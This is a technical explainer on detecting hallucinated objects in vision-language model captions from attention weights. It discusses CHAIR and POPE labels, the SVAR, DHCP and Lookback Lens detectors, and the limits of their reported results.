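# Detecting hallucinated objects from a vision-language model's attention to the image

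## What is being detected, and how attention is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that receives an image along with text and answers in text. When asked to describe a photograph, it writes fluent prose that is mostly right, but it sometimes names an object that the photograph does not show, such as a bench. Researchers call this object hallucination. Earlier captioning systems had the same problem. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions, depending on the system. They noted that many visually impaired people who rely on automatic captions care more that a caption is correct than that it is complete.

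One family of detectors is designed to identify these words from the model's attention weights, which the model already computes for every word it produces. The detectors compare how much attention goes to the image and how much goes to text. They need no second model to check the caption and no human annotation at the time of use, so they take very few resources to run.

### How the model writes a caption

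*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a vision-language model as having three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connecting network converts those vectors into a form that a language model can take as input, and the language model produces the text. Each converted vector is an image token. The number of image tokens depends on the connecting network. LLaVA-1.5, the open model that most of this research uses, has 576 per image, while MiniGPT-4 has 32, according to *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Text also enters as tokens, each a word or part of a word.

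The language model works one token at a time. It starts from the image and the instruction, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the input and repeats. The probability of a whole caption is therefore a product:

$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_k \Pr(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x)$$

Here x is the image and the instruction, y<sub>k</sub> is the token at step k, and y<sub><k</sub> is everything the model generated before that step.

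Every word the model generates has two possible sources, the image and the preceding words. Rohrbach and colleagues describe a system that captioned a picture as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, although the picture had no fork. A classifier given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. A language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" as the most likely next word. In this case, the preceding words explain the error better than the image does.

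When an object word consists of several tokens, Jiang and colleagues keep only the first, as does most other work. Below, "object token" means that first token.

### Attention weights sum to 1

A language model of this type is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a number of attention heads that work in parallel. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so 1,024 heads in all. At every position in the text, a head decides how much to take from each token up to that point. It does so by computing a query vector q for the current position i and a key vector k for every available position j, and scoring each pair:

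$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the weights at one position are positive and sum to 1. The head uses these weights to take a weighted average of information from the tokens.

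Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, sort the tokens into four groups: a start token that opens every sequence and has no content, the image tokens, the instruction, and the words the model has already generated. Adding up the weights within each group gives

$$s_{start} + s_{image} + s_{instruction} + s_{generated} = 1$$

Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to the start token, 0.30 to the image, 0.05 to the instruction and 0.15 to the generated words. These shares must sum to 1, so if the image's share drops to 0.20 at the next object word, the other groups must gain 0.10 in total. That 0.10 may go to the generated words or just as well to the start token. Low attention to the image and high attention to earlier words are therefore partly the same measurement. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute the correlations between their four sums to this constraint.

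The shares also depend on how many tokens each group has. If a head scored all tokens equally, and the start token and instruction made up 40 tokens, LLaVA's 576 image tokens would receive 92% of the attention after 10 generated tokens and 80% after 100. MiniGPT-4's 32 image tokens would receive 39% and 19%. In this example, the image's share falls only because the total number of tokens grows. Real heads are far from uniform, but new tokens take some of their attention too.

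Detectors differ mainly in how they summarise the attention weights. The visual attention ratio (VAR) is the share of one head's attention that goes to the image. The summed visual attention ratio (SVAR) averages VAR over the heads in each layer and adds up those averages over layers. The lookback ratio compares the mean weight per source token with the mean weight per generated token.

### Two places to read the attention

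Papers that report "the attention of the object word" differ in which position they mean. If a caption so far reads "a man on a" and the next word will be "bench", the model predicts "bench" at the position of the last "a". "Bench" gets its own position, with its own attention weights, only after the model has chosen it and added it to the input.

Jiang and colleagues take their attention weights from the position that predicts the object word. The formula printed in *PAS* takes them from the object word's own position and omits the word's attention to itself, so the four sums above fall short of 1 by that amount. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) give their detector the weights from both positions.

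Attention at the position that predicts a word is part of the computation that chooses it, while attention at the word's own position is computed after the choice and helps predict what follows, so it cannot be a cause of that word. It may still be informative, because a query computed from "bench" could match some image patches strongly if there is a bench and match none strongly if there isn't. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues read the first layer by default, where a token has not yet exchanged information with any other, so the query at the word's own position depends only on the word and its position.

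### Labelling object words with CHAIR

Testing a detector requires knowing which object words are hallucinated. Nearly all the work uses CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a procedure that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It relies on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked objects from 80 categories and that other people have captioned.

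CHAIR splits the generated caption into words, makes them singular, and looks each one up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as "person". It handles compounds separately, so that "hot dog" doesn't count as "dog". It then compares the categories it has found with those in the image, which it takes from both the annotators' object labels and the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone produced hallucination rates that were too high. The labels miss some objects that captions mention. For example, COCO has a category "dining table", but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which nobody labelled. Human captions, in turn, leave out much of what is in the picture.

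Two summary figures come out of this:

$$CHAIR_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad CHAIR_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

One caption in the 2018 paper describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image contains no bench. One of the three objects is wrong, so the caption's CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 0.33 and its CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1. CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is high for long descriptions by current models. Jiang and colleagues measured 53% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and Zohrabi and colleagues about 25% for Qwen3-VL, a newer open model.

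Detection research uses the labels on individual words and makes little use of the summary figures. Jiang and colleagues obtained 4,397 real object tokens and 1,842 hallucinated ones from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 2,000 COCO images.

These labels cover only 80 object categories, so they miss invented objects outside those categories, such as a fireplace. They also miss wrong colours, counts and positions. Within the categories, the labels depend heavily on the synonym list. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) gives the example of an image whose human caption mentions only a "puppy". A model that correctly writes "dog" is counted as hallucinating unless the list maps "puppy" to "dog". Li and colleagues note that people wrote these matching rules by hand for an older kind of caption, and that the rules can misclassify what newer models write. They also found that the summary figures depend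 on how the request is worded. When they asked an early LLaVA model for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", CHAIR<sub>i</sub> rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and the captions were about 40% longer.

Annotators also miss objects. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017 re-annotated, which yielded 51,487 objects, compared with 36,781 in the original. In a sample that experts reviewed, the original annotation lacked 13.1% of visible objects. These figures overstate the problem for CHAIR, which only checks whether a category occurs in the image. If the annotators marked eleven chairs and missed a twelfth, "chair" still counts as correct. Most of the added objects were small, hidden or crowded together. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the new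 annotators largely agreed, the number of missing objects fell from 16,219 to 2,685.

*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), which checked whole categories on 500 COCO images, is a better guide to the size of the error. Of the objects that the annotation implied were absent, 1.7% were visible, and another 4.3% depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. The annotators had missed people in the background and behind glass. Errors in the other direction were more common. Of the objects that the annotation listed as present, 9.3% were not there and 13.8% were ambiguous. Typical mistakes were a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli. So some object tokens counted as real are hallucinations that match an error in the annotation.

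These errors may not be random, and they could make attention look like a better signal of hallucination than it is, whereas random errors would make every detector look slightly worse. Annotators overlook small and half-hidden objects, and a small object covers few image tokens, so it might also draw little attention. If a model correctly named such an object, the token would be wrongly labeled as hallucinated and would also have weak attention to the image. None of the work described so far measures how large this effect is.

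### POPE asks yes or no

Li and colleagues proposed a different test because of the weaknesses they saw in CHAIR. Their Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, or POPE, asks the model questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and checks whether it answers yes or no, so there are no captions to parse. The usual version uses 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen at random, from categories that are frequent in the dataset, or from categories that often occur together with what is in the image. The last method, which Li and colleagues call adversarial, is usually the hardest for models.

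POPE still depends on COCO's annotations, so it inherits the errors that Neuhaus and Hein found. It also differs from captioning because the object word is already in the question and the model answers only yes or no. The model therefore generates no object token at which to read attention, and no long text that competes with the image. A detector that works on captions may not work on POPE, and success on POPE is weak evidence that a detector will work on captions.

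### Scores and base rates

A detector gives each object token a score, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict. A threshold that misses fewer hallucinations usually raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so chance is 50% and perfect ranking is 100%. The other common measures use precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that are flagged). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, and average precision summarises precision over all thresholds.

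Most object words are real, and this affects some measures much more than others. Zohrabi and colleagues point out that on their COCO captions, a classifier that ignores its input and calls every object word real is more than 84% accurate. If we assume that 84% of object words are real, that classifier scores as follows.

| Measure | Real objects as the positive class | Hallucinated objects as the positive class |
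|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Recall | 100% | 0% |
| F1 | 91% | 0% |
| Average precision | 84% | 16% |
| AUROC | 50% | 50% |

Papers disagree on which class is positive. Jiang and colleagues and Zohrabi and colleagues treat real objects as positive. *MetaToken* (2024), an earlier detector, codes hallucinated objects as 1, and Hoang-Xuan and colleagues define their score so that higher means more likely hallucinated. The choice doesn't change AUROC if the sign of the score is also flipped, but it greatly affects F1 and average precision, and even an F1 of 91% can be uninformative.

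The base rate varies between studies. About 70% of the tokens counted by Jiang and colleagues refer to real objects, so ranking them at random would give an average precision of about 70%, compared with 84% on the captions of Zohrabi and colleagues. Part of this gap may come from how each team counts repeated mentions. In tests with yes/no questions, the designer chooses the ratio of absent to present objects. POPE uses one absent object for each present one, while *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds a test on Pascal VOC, a smaller dataset with 20 categories, that has three absent objects for each present one.

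Even when the mix of questions is fixed, the share of hallucinations among a model's yes answers depends on how often the model wrongly answers yes. In Neuhaus and Hein's results on the original POPE labels, InternVL2.5-26B, an open model, wrongly answered yes 60 times on the random selection and 361 times on the adversarial one, with 1,402 correct yeses on each. Hallucinations therefore made up about 4% of its yes answers on the random selection and 20% on the adversarial one. AUROC is the safest figure to compare across such sets, though it also depends on which objects a test contains and how hard they are to tell apart.

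### Prediction and reliance

A high AUROC shows that a signal predicts the label, but not that the signal explains the hallucination. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues take roughly the view that low attention to the image means the model was not using it, and that this is why the model hallucinated. They argue that information passes between tokens only through attention, so attention weights can show what a word depended on.

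But whether a word relied on the image is a question about what would have happened with a different image. Causal reliance, in the sense that matters here, is the change in the probability of a word when someone removes or replaces the visual evidence. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also give a version of this idea in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the image reduces uncertainty about the next token:

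$$I(v; Y_k \mid y_{<k}, t) = H(Y_k \mid y_{<k}, t) - H(Y_k \mid y_{<k}, v, t)$$

Here v is the image, t the instruction, Y<sub>k</sub> the next token and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Estimating the first term means running the model on the same text with other images, one for each object category. On COCO that takes 80 extra passes, and this added computation is the stated reason for using attention weights instead.

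A signal can predict hallucination without measuring how much the model relied on the image. Word position is one such signal, since hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, as Zohrabi and colleagues show. Reliance and correctness also don't always go together. A model that calls a scooter a motorcycle has relied on the image but is still wrong. A model that adds a dining table because the sentence already mentions plates and forks may be right without having relied on the image for the table.

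For every detector in this family, we should ask both whether attention predicts which object words are hallucinated and whether it measures how much the model relied on the image to produce them.

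## The case that weak attention to the image marks a hallucinated object

When a model names a bench that the photograph shows, it should get some of the information for that word from the image tokens, and it may draw less on them when it names a bench that isn't there. Jiang and colleagues made the most detailed case for this idea in November 2024 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed object hallucination to the language side, arguing that the model relies more on its own text as a caption grows longer. Jiang and colleagues thought this neglected how the language model processes the image tokens it receives, and that errors in that processing could matter more.

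### From attention weights to a single score

For a generated token y<sub>k</sub>, the visual attention ratio (VAR) of head h in layer ℓ is

$$VAR^{(\ell,h)}(y_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(\ell,h)}_{p,i}$$

Here n is the number of image tokens, p is the position at which the model predicts y<sub>k</sub>, and A is the attention weight that this position gives to image token i. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so each object token has 1,024 such values.

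The summed visual attention ratio (SVAR) reduces them to one number. With H heads per layer and a chosen range of layers from ℓ<sub>s</sub> to ℓ<sub>e</sub>, it is

$$SVAR(y_k) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_e} \sum_{h=1}^{H} VAR^{(\ell,h)}(y_k)$$

Suppose a model has only two layers with two heads each, and its caption names a dog, a bench and a ball.

| Word | Layer 1, head 1 | Layer 1, head 2 | Layer 2, head 1 | Layer 2, head 2 | SVAR |
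|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| bench | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| ball | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

For "dog", the layer averages are 0.20 and 0.35, which sum to 0.55. A detector with a threshold of 0.45 would flag "bench" and pass the other two. "Dog" and "ball" get the same score although the attention heads behave very differently for the two words, so SVAR discards information that a more flexible detector could use. The highest possible SVAR equals the number of layers in the sum, here 2. Dividing SVAR by that number gives the average share of attention that goes to the image.

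### Two stages in the middle layers

Jiang and colleagues first looked for the layers that use the image when the model names an object correctly. They used the 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B's greedily decoded descriptions of 2,000 COCO images. Average attention to the image stayed high for the real tokens from layer 5 to layer 26, counting from 0.

They then used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector to see which word it is closest to. For the vector v of an image token at layer ℓ, the lens computes

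$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W v^{\ell})$$

where W is the matrix that the model normally applies only to its final vector, to predict the next token. In an example in which the model correctly names a bus and a car, the closest words had little to do with the image patches in the earlier layers. From layer 19 to layer 26 they matched what the patches showed. Jiang and colleagues also applied the lens to the output of each layer's attention heads, to see how strongly it pointed to the object word that the model went on to produce. This contribution was low in layers 5–18 and higher in layers 19–26.

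They infer two stages from these patterns, an idea they took from earlier work on how language models recall facts. In layers 5–18, which they call visual information enrichment, the position that will predict the object word collects information from image tokens that don't yet correspond to recognisable words. In layers 19–26, which they call semantic refinement, the image tokens carry recognisable meanings, and the model uses these to choose a word. They assign layers 0–4 to low-level image processing. They assign the last five layers to grammar, because attention to the image is low there and the lens mostly returns punctuation and conjunctions.

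The reason why weak attention might lead to a hallucination is easiest to see from what a head computes. Its output is a weighted average over tokens, which we can split into an image part and a text part:

$$o = VAR \cdot \bar{u}_{image} + (1 - VAR) \cdot \bar{u}_{text}$$

Here ū<sub>image</sub> is the average of what the image tokens contribute, weighted by the attention each receives, and ū<sub>text</sub> is the same average for all other tokens. If VAR drops from 0.12 to 0.09, the image's share shrinks by a quarter. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that too little visual information then reaches the position that predicts the object word during enrichment, and that during refinement the model attaches the meaning of a different object to this imprecise information. They add that the heads tend to attend to different objects when the model hallucinates, so the information that does arrive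 mixes those objects.

This mechanism is plausible but incomplete. VAR sets the proportions of the mix, but the equation shows that the effect on the word also depends on what ū<sub>image</sub> contains and how large it is. If the image signal is clear, a small share of it may be enough to name the object correctly, while a larger share won't help if the signal is irrelevant.

The evidence for the two stages is also weaker than the evidence that attention differs between real and hallucinated tokens. The model's output layer was trained on vectors from the last layer, so an image token at layer 10 might already encode "bus" in a form that the logit lens can't decode. The model would then be interpreting the image earlier than the lens indicates. Jiang and colleagues concede that identifying the exact range of each stage "remains somewhat subjective". They place enrichment in layers 3–14 for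 MiniGPT-4 and in layers 3–13 for Shikra, another open model of similar size.

### How well the sum separates real from hallucinated objects

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mean SVAR over layers 5–18 was 1.70 for real object tokens and 1.25 for hallucinated ones. This means that an average of 12.1% of the attention in each of the 14 layers went to the image for real objects, and 8.9% for hallucinated ones. The table below gives the results for all four models that Jiang and colleagues tested, with SVAR converted to this per-layer average. Real objects are the positive class.

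| Model | Layers | Image share, real | Image share, hallucinated | Real tokens among all | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 12.1% | 8.9% | 70.5% | 74% | 88% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 10.7% | 7.6% | 72.5% | 75% | 89% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 3–14 | 18.8% | 13.9% | 75.4% | 74% | 90% |
| Shikra-7B | 3–13 | 53.3% | 49.4% | 70.4% | 68% | 84% |

The difference goes in the predicted direction in every model, and a t-test on LLaVA-1.5-7B gives a p-value of about 10<sup>−213</sup>. The p-value is that small mostly because there are so many tokens, and the test wrongly treats tokens from the same caption as independent. The size of the difference is more informative. The t-statistic implies that the two means are about 0.9 standard deviations apart, so the two groups overlap heavily.

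If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the AUROC would be 74%, which is the value Jiang and colleagues measured, so the assumption is reasonable here. A threshold halfway between the two means would then catch about 1,240 of the 1,842 hallucinated tokens but also flag about 1,435 of the 4,397 real ones, so more than half of the warnings would be false.

SVAR's average precision of 88% is 17 or 18 points above chance, since a random ranking would already score about 70%. MiniGPT-4 has the highest average precision in the table partly because it has the highest share of real tokens, and its gain over chance is smaller than LLaVA's.

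SVAR is still a good detector for such a simple method. It has no trained parameters, and the only things to choose are the threshold and the range of layers. Jiang and colleagues compared it with internal confidence, an earlier method that applies the logit lens to every image token at every layer and takes the highest probability for the object word. SVAR did better on both LLaVA models and on MiniGPT-4. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, its AUROC was 75%, compared with 66% for internal confidence.

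On Shikra, internal confidence did slightly better than SVAR, at 70% to 68%, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. They suggest that SVAR is less sensitive to the difference between real and hallucinated objects in Shikra because the model gives a very large share of its attention to the image at nearly all layers. The table fits that explanation, since a hallucinated object in Shikra receives about four times the image share of a real object in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A threshold that works on one model can therefore fail on another, so attention to the image should be judged weak or strong relative to other objects in the same model.

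Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, raise a different objection, that summing attention over the whole image ignores where it lands. The sum can also be high because of attention sinks, tokens that draw much attention but contribute little information.

### A classifier on all the heads, and the problem of the early layers

Averaging over heads can hide differences between words, as in the "dog" and "ball" example. Jiang and colleagues therefore also trained a small two-layer neural network on the separate VAR values of all heads in a range of layers. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this for several layer ranges in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

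| Layers | VAR values per token | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 160 | 82.61% | 89.57% | 66.22% |
| 5–18 | 448 | 84.46% | 90.19% | 72.34% |
| 19–26 | 256 | 81.49% | 87.34% | 68.88% |
| 27–31 | 160 | 77.72% | 84.30% | 63.56% |
| 0–31 | 1,024 | 84.46% | 90.28% | 71.28% |

The recall column must refer to hallucinated tokens, because a classifier that found only 72% of the real ones could not be right on more than about 80% of all tokens. If the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset, the network on layers 5–18 finds 72% of the hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags about 10% of the real ones. About three in four of its warnings are then correct, which is far better than the single sum achieves. Evidently, much of the information is in which heads attend to the image, which the total doesn't show.

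The table may not confirm that layers 5–18 matter most, as Jiang and colleagues say it does. Layers 0–4 come within 0.62 AUROC points of layers 5–18, with about a third as many inputs. That gap may well be chance, because an AUROC near 90% has a sampling error of about one percentage point on a test set of roughly 1,250 tokens. Adding all the other layers to layers 5–18 raises the AUROC by only 0.09 points, which suggests that the ranges carry largely the same information.

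This near-tie is hard to explain on the two-stage account. If hallucinations arise because the model gathers too little visual information in layers 5–18, it isn't obvious why attention in earlier layers predicts them almost as well. In layer 0, tokens have not yet exchanged information, so the query depends only on a word such as "a" and its position, and attention there can't reflect a search for a bench. By layer 4 the tokens have exchanged some information, but Jiang and colleagues themselves attribute only low-level image processing to these early layers.

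One possible explanation is that attention in the early layers mainly tracks how far the caption has progressed. Zohrabi and colleagues found that attention to the image falls quickly in the first ten layers as the caption proceeds but stays fairly stable in the last ten. Hallucinated objects tend to come late, so a classifier could do well on layers 0–4 by detecting a word's position. Jiang and colleagues plot the positions of real and hallucinated tokens, but their tests do not control for position or repetition. This explanation could also partly apply to layers 5–18.

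They explain the strong result in other layers by saying that the pattern in layers 5–18 is explicit, so a plain sum reveals it, while the patterns elsewhere are implicit and a network has to learn them. They may be right, but they report the AUROC of the plain sum only for the enrichment layers. The same figure for layers 0–4 would settle whether they are. They also raised attention to the image in different ranges of layers, an experiment that bears on whether attention is a cause of hallucination. For detection, the table supports a weaker claim than theirs, which is that the middle layers are a good place to read the signal and the last five are worse.

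The 90% may also overstate how well the network would do on new images. Jiang and colleagues split a dataset of object tokens, about three per image on average, 80 to 20 into training and test sets. They don't mention, in the paper or its supplement, keeping all tokens from one image in the same set. If they split the tokens at random, most test tokens had another token from the same caption in the training set. For a caption with three object tokens, the chance of this is 96%. Tokens from the same caption share an image and much of their text, and two of them may name the same absent object. A network with hundreds of inputs could learn to recognise these similarities, which would inflate its test score.

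The supplement also describes a search over four network sizes and three learning rates for each range of layers, without mentioning a separate validation set. If Jiang and colleagues picked the best of the twelve combinations by test score, every figure in the table is somewhat too high. Neither problem affects the 74% for SVAR, because SVAR involves no training.

### DHCP keeps the whole attention pattern

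*DHCP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), short for Detecting Hallucinations by Cross-modal Attention Patterns, keeps a separate attention value for each image token. Cross-modal attention here means the attention that generated text gives to image tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image tokens and 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 589,824 values, compared with 1,024 for VAR.

If the answer has M tokens and A<sub>m</sub> holds the attention values of the m-th one, the detector's input is their average:

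$$A = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} A_m$$

A two-layer neural network with 128 hidden units takes this input and classifies the whole answer as hallucinated or not. For LLaVA, the first layer alone has about 75 million weights, which is still small compared with a model that has 7 billion. The detector requires no extra run of the vision-language model. Because only 10–20% of the examples were hallucinated, Zhang and colleagues oversampled them during training.

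This design does not require hallucination to coincide with weak attention. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the attention of InstructBLIP, an open model with 32 image tokens, the eighth image token received noticeably more attention in hallucinated answers than in correct ones. DHCP therefore supports the broad claim that attention to the image differs when a model hallucinates, but it only indirectly supports the narrower claim that this attention is weaker.

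Their main test uses yes/no questions in the style of POPE. They split 22,670 COCO images into 18,136 for training and 4,534 for testing, and generated over 400,000 questions about them. No image appears in both sets, which makes the split cleaner than that of Jiang and colleagues. On LLaVA-1.5, the detector found 86% of the hallucinated answers, and 82% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer open model, both figures were around 87%.

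However, Zhang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a "no" about an object that is in the picture. On the standard POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" for 20.8% of the objects that were present and "yes" for about 5% of those that were absent, so about four in five of its errors were missed objects rather than invented ones. The high scores mostly show that attention can be used to detect when a model has missed an object.

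The detector was also sensitive to the model's uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues took the questions that the model answered correctly and compared those that DHCP had wrongly flagged with the rest. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" differed by 0.49 on average in the flagged cases and by 0.79 in the others. They argue that these false alarms are useful because the model may have guessed. The result could also mean that the detector partly recovers information already in the output probabilities.

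Hallucinations were much harder to detect in captions. Zhang and colleagues labelled a caption as hallucinated if CHAIR found at least one object in it that was not in the image, and they tested the detector on 40,504 captions from each model. They compared their results with random guessing, but flagging every caption is a stronger baseline for F1.

| Model | Captions with a hallucination | F1 of DHCP | F1 from flagging every caption |
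|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8% | 75.8% | 68.3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 46.9% | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.0% | 45.1% | 38.8% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 28.2% | 45.7% | 44.0% |

On InternVL-2.5-4B, another open model, the trained detector is hardly better than flagging everything. Zhang and colleagues say a likely reason is that the detector receives an average over the caption's tokens, so two hallucinated tokens in a 50-token caption make up only 4% of that average. When Zhang and colleagues applied the trained detector to single tokens of a caption about two kites, it did pick out hallucinated words, but this is one example, and they left training on individual tokens for later work.

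Performance also fell when a detector trained on COCO questions was tested on GQA, another image dataset. F1 for hallucinated answers dropped from 84% to 44% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 87% to 51% on Qwen2.5-VL. Part of that drop may come from the labels, since people annotated the objects in COCO, while Zhang and colleagues used an automatic segmentation model to find those in GQA. But the detector's first layer has 75 million weights, so it could also have learned a lot that is specific to COCO.

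The September 2026 paper *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* independently compares SVAR and DHCP on captions of COCO images, with the same training and test data for both. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SVAR reached an AUROC of 80.9% and DHCP 81.8%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B the figures were 74.2% and 72.0%, and on InternVL-2.5-4B they were 82.5% and 78.8%. Another team could therefore reproduce the signal, including on models newer than LLaVA-1.5. DHCP did not consistently outperform SVAR, even though the full attention pattern it uses contains everything that SVAR measures.

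## The case for comparing attention to the image with attention to the model's own words

SVAR measures how much attention goes to the image, but not whether the rest goes to the start token or to the words the model has already written. Several researchers think attention to the model's own words is riskier than attention to the start token, because a model that relies on them can name an object just because it fits the text, like the fork on the plate of food. They therefore compare attention to the image with attention to the model's own words, or measure the latter directly.

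### Lookback Lens, a detector for text

The idea comes from work on text-only models. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which a model is given a news article or passage containing the right facts and still writes something the source doesn't support. They suspected this happens when the model attends too little to the source and too much to its own output.

For each head, they took the mean attention weight per source token and the mean per generated token, and combined them into a lookback ratio:

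$$LR = \frac{s_{source}/N}{s_{source}/N + s_{generated}/n}$$

Here s<sub>source</sub> and s<sub>generated</sub> are the head's total attention to each group, N is the number of source tokens, and n is the number of tokens generated so far. A ratio of 0.5 means that source tokens and generated tokens get the same average weight.

LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the model they used, has 1,024 heads, so every generated token yields a vector of 1,024 ratios. To judge a span of text, Chuang and colleagues averaged the vectors of its tokens into a single vector v̄ and passed it to a logistic regression:

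$$P(\text{factual}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{v} + b)$$

The vector w contains one learned weight per head, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Some weights can be negative, so more attention to the source doesn't have to count as a good sign in every head.

For training data, the model summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions using a passage. GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans, and its verdicts agreed with human ones 97% of the time in a check on 70 summaries. Chuang and colleagues tested the classifier on spans whose boundaries GPT-4o had drawn and on sliding windows of eight tokens. They counted a window as hallucinated if any part of it was hallucinated.

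| AUROC on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Tested on answers | Tested on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Given spans, trained on the same task | 91.2% | 88.8% |
| Given spans, trained on the other task | 82.0% | 85.3% |
| Sliding windows, trained on the same task | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| Sliding windows, trained on the other task | 66.0% | 66.1% |

These were good results in 2024. When the spans were given, the ratios did about as well as classifiers that use the model's hidden states, the much larger internal vectors from which it predicts the next word. The results were weak in the last row, where a classifier trained on one task and applied to the other without known span boundaries scored closer to chance than to its own results on the first task. Detectors of hallucinated objects mostly avoid this problem because the object word marks where to look.

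Chuang and colleagues also tried applying a detector trained on a 7B model to the larger LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. The 13B model's 1,600 heads have no obvious match to the 7B model's 1,024, so they fitted a linear regression to reconstruct the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's. A detector trained on the 7B model's answers then reached 73.5% on the 13B model's summaries, and one trained on the 7B model's summaries reached 78.2% on the 13B model's answers. Detectors trained on the 13B model reached 84.0% and 84.3% on the same cross-task tests.

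A mapping like this is necessary because heads with the same number behave differently in different models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the ratios at matching heads had a correlation of 0.04. In layer 30, for example, head 13 had a ratio near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral.

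A later test on text was less favourable. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) applied Lookback Lens to the output of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored its predictions token by token. With eight-token windows, its F1 was 20.5% on one set of texts and below 1% on two others, because the classifier had learned to label almost everything as correct. A detector can have an AUROC of 85% and an F1 near zero if hallucinated tokens are rare and the threshold is badly placed, but flagging words in practice requires setting a threshold.

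### What averaging per token does to the ratio

Adapting the formula to images looks easy, since the image tokens can simply take the place of the source. Suppose a head in LLaVA-1.5 gives 0.30 of its attention to the 576 image tokens and 0.20 to the generated words, and that these shares don't change as the caption grows. After 10 generated tokens the ratio is

$$LR = \frac{0.30/576}{0.30/576 + 0.20/10} = \frac{0.00052}{0.00052 + 0.02} \approx 0.025$$

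After 40 tokens, the 0.20 is spread over four times as many words, so the mean per word falls to 0.005 and the ratio rises to about 0.094. The head has not changed how it divides its attention between image and text, and VAR stays at 0.30.

Writing the ratio as odds separates the two influences:

$$\frac{LR}{1 - LR} = \frac{s_{image}}{s_{generated}} \cdot \frac{n}{N}$$

The first factor is the comparison we want, and the second is the length of the caption divided by N, which is constant here. Text-only models have the same second factor, but their N varies with the length of the source.

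Length can affect VAR as well as the lookback ratio. The table below includes the earlier example of a head that scores every token equally, using a prompt with 40 tokens besides the image.

| Generated tokens | VAR, fixed shares | Lookback ratio, fixed shares | VAR, equal scores | Lookback ratio, equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.094 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
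| 100 | 0.30 | 0.207 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In a head of the second kind, VAR falls with length while the lookback ratio stays constant. Real heads lie between these cases and differ from one another, so neither measure is independent of length in general.

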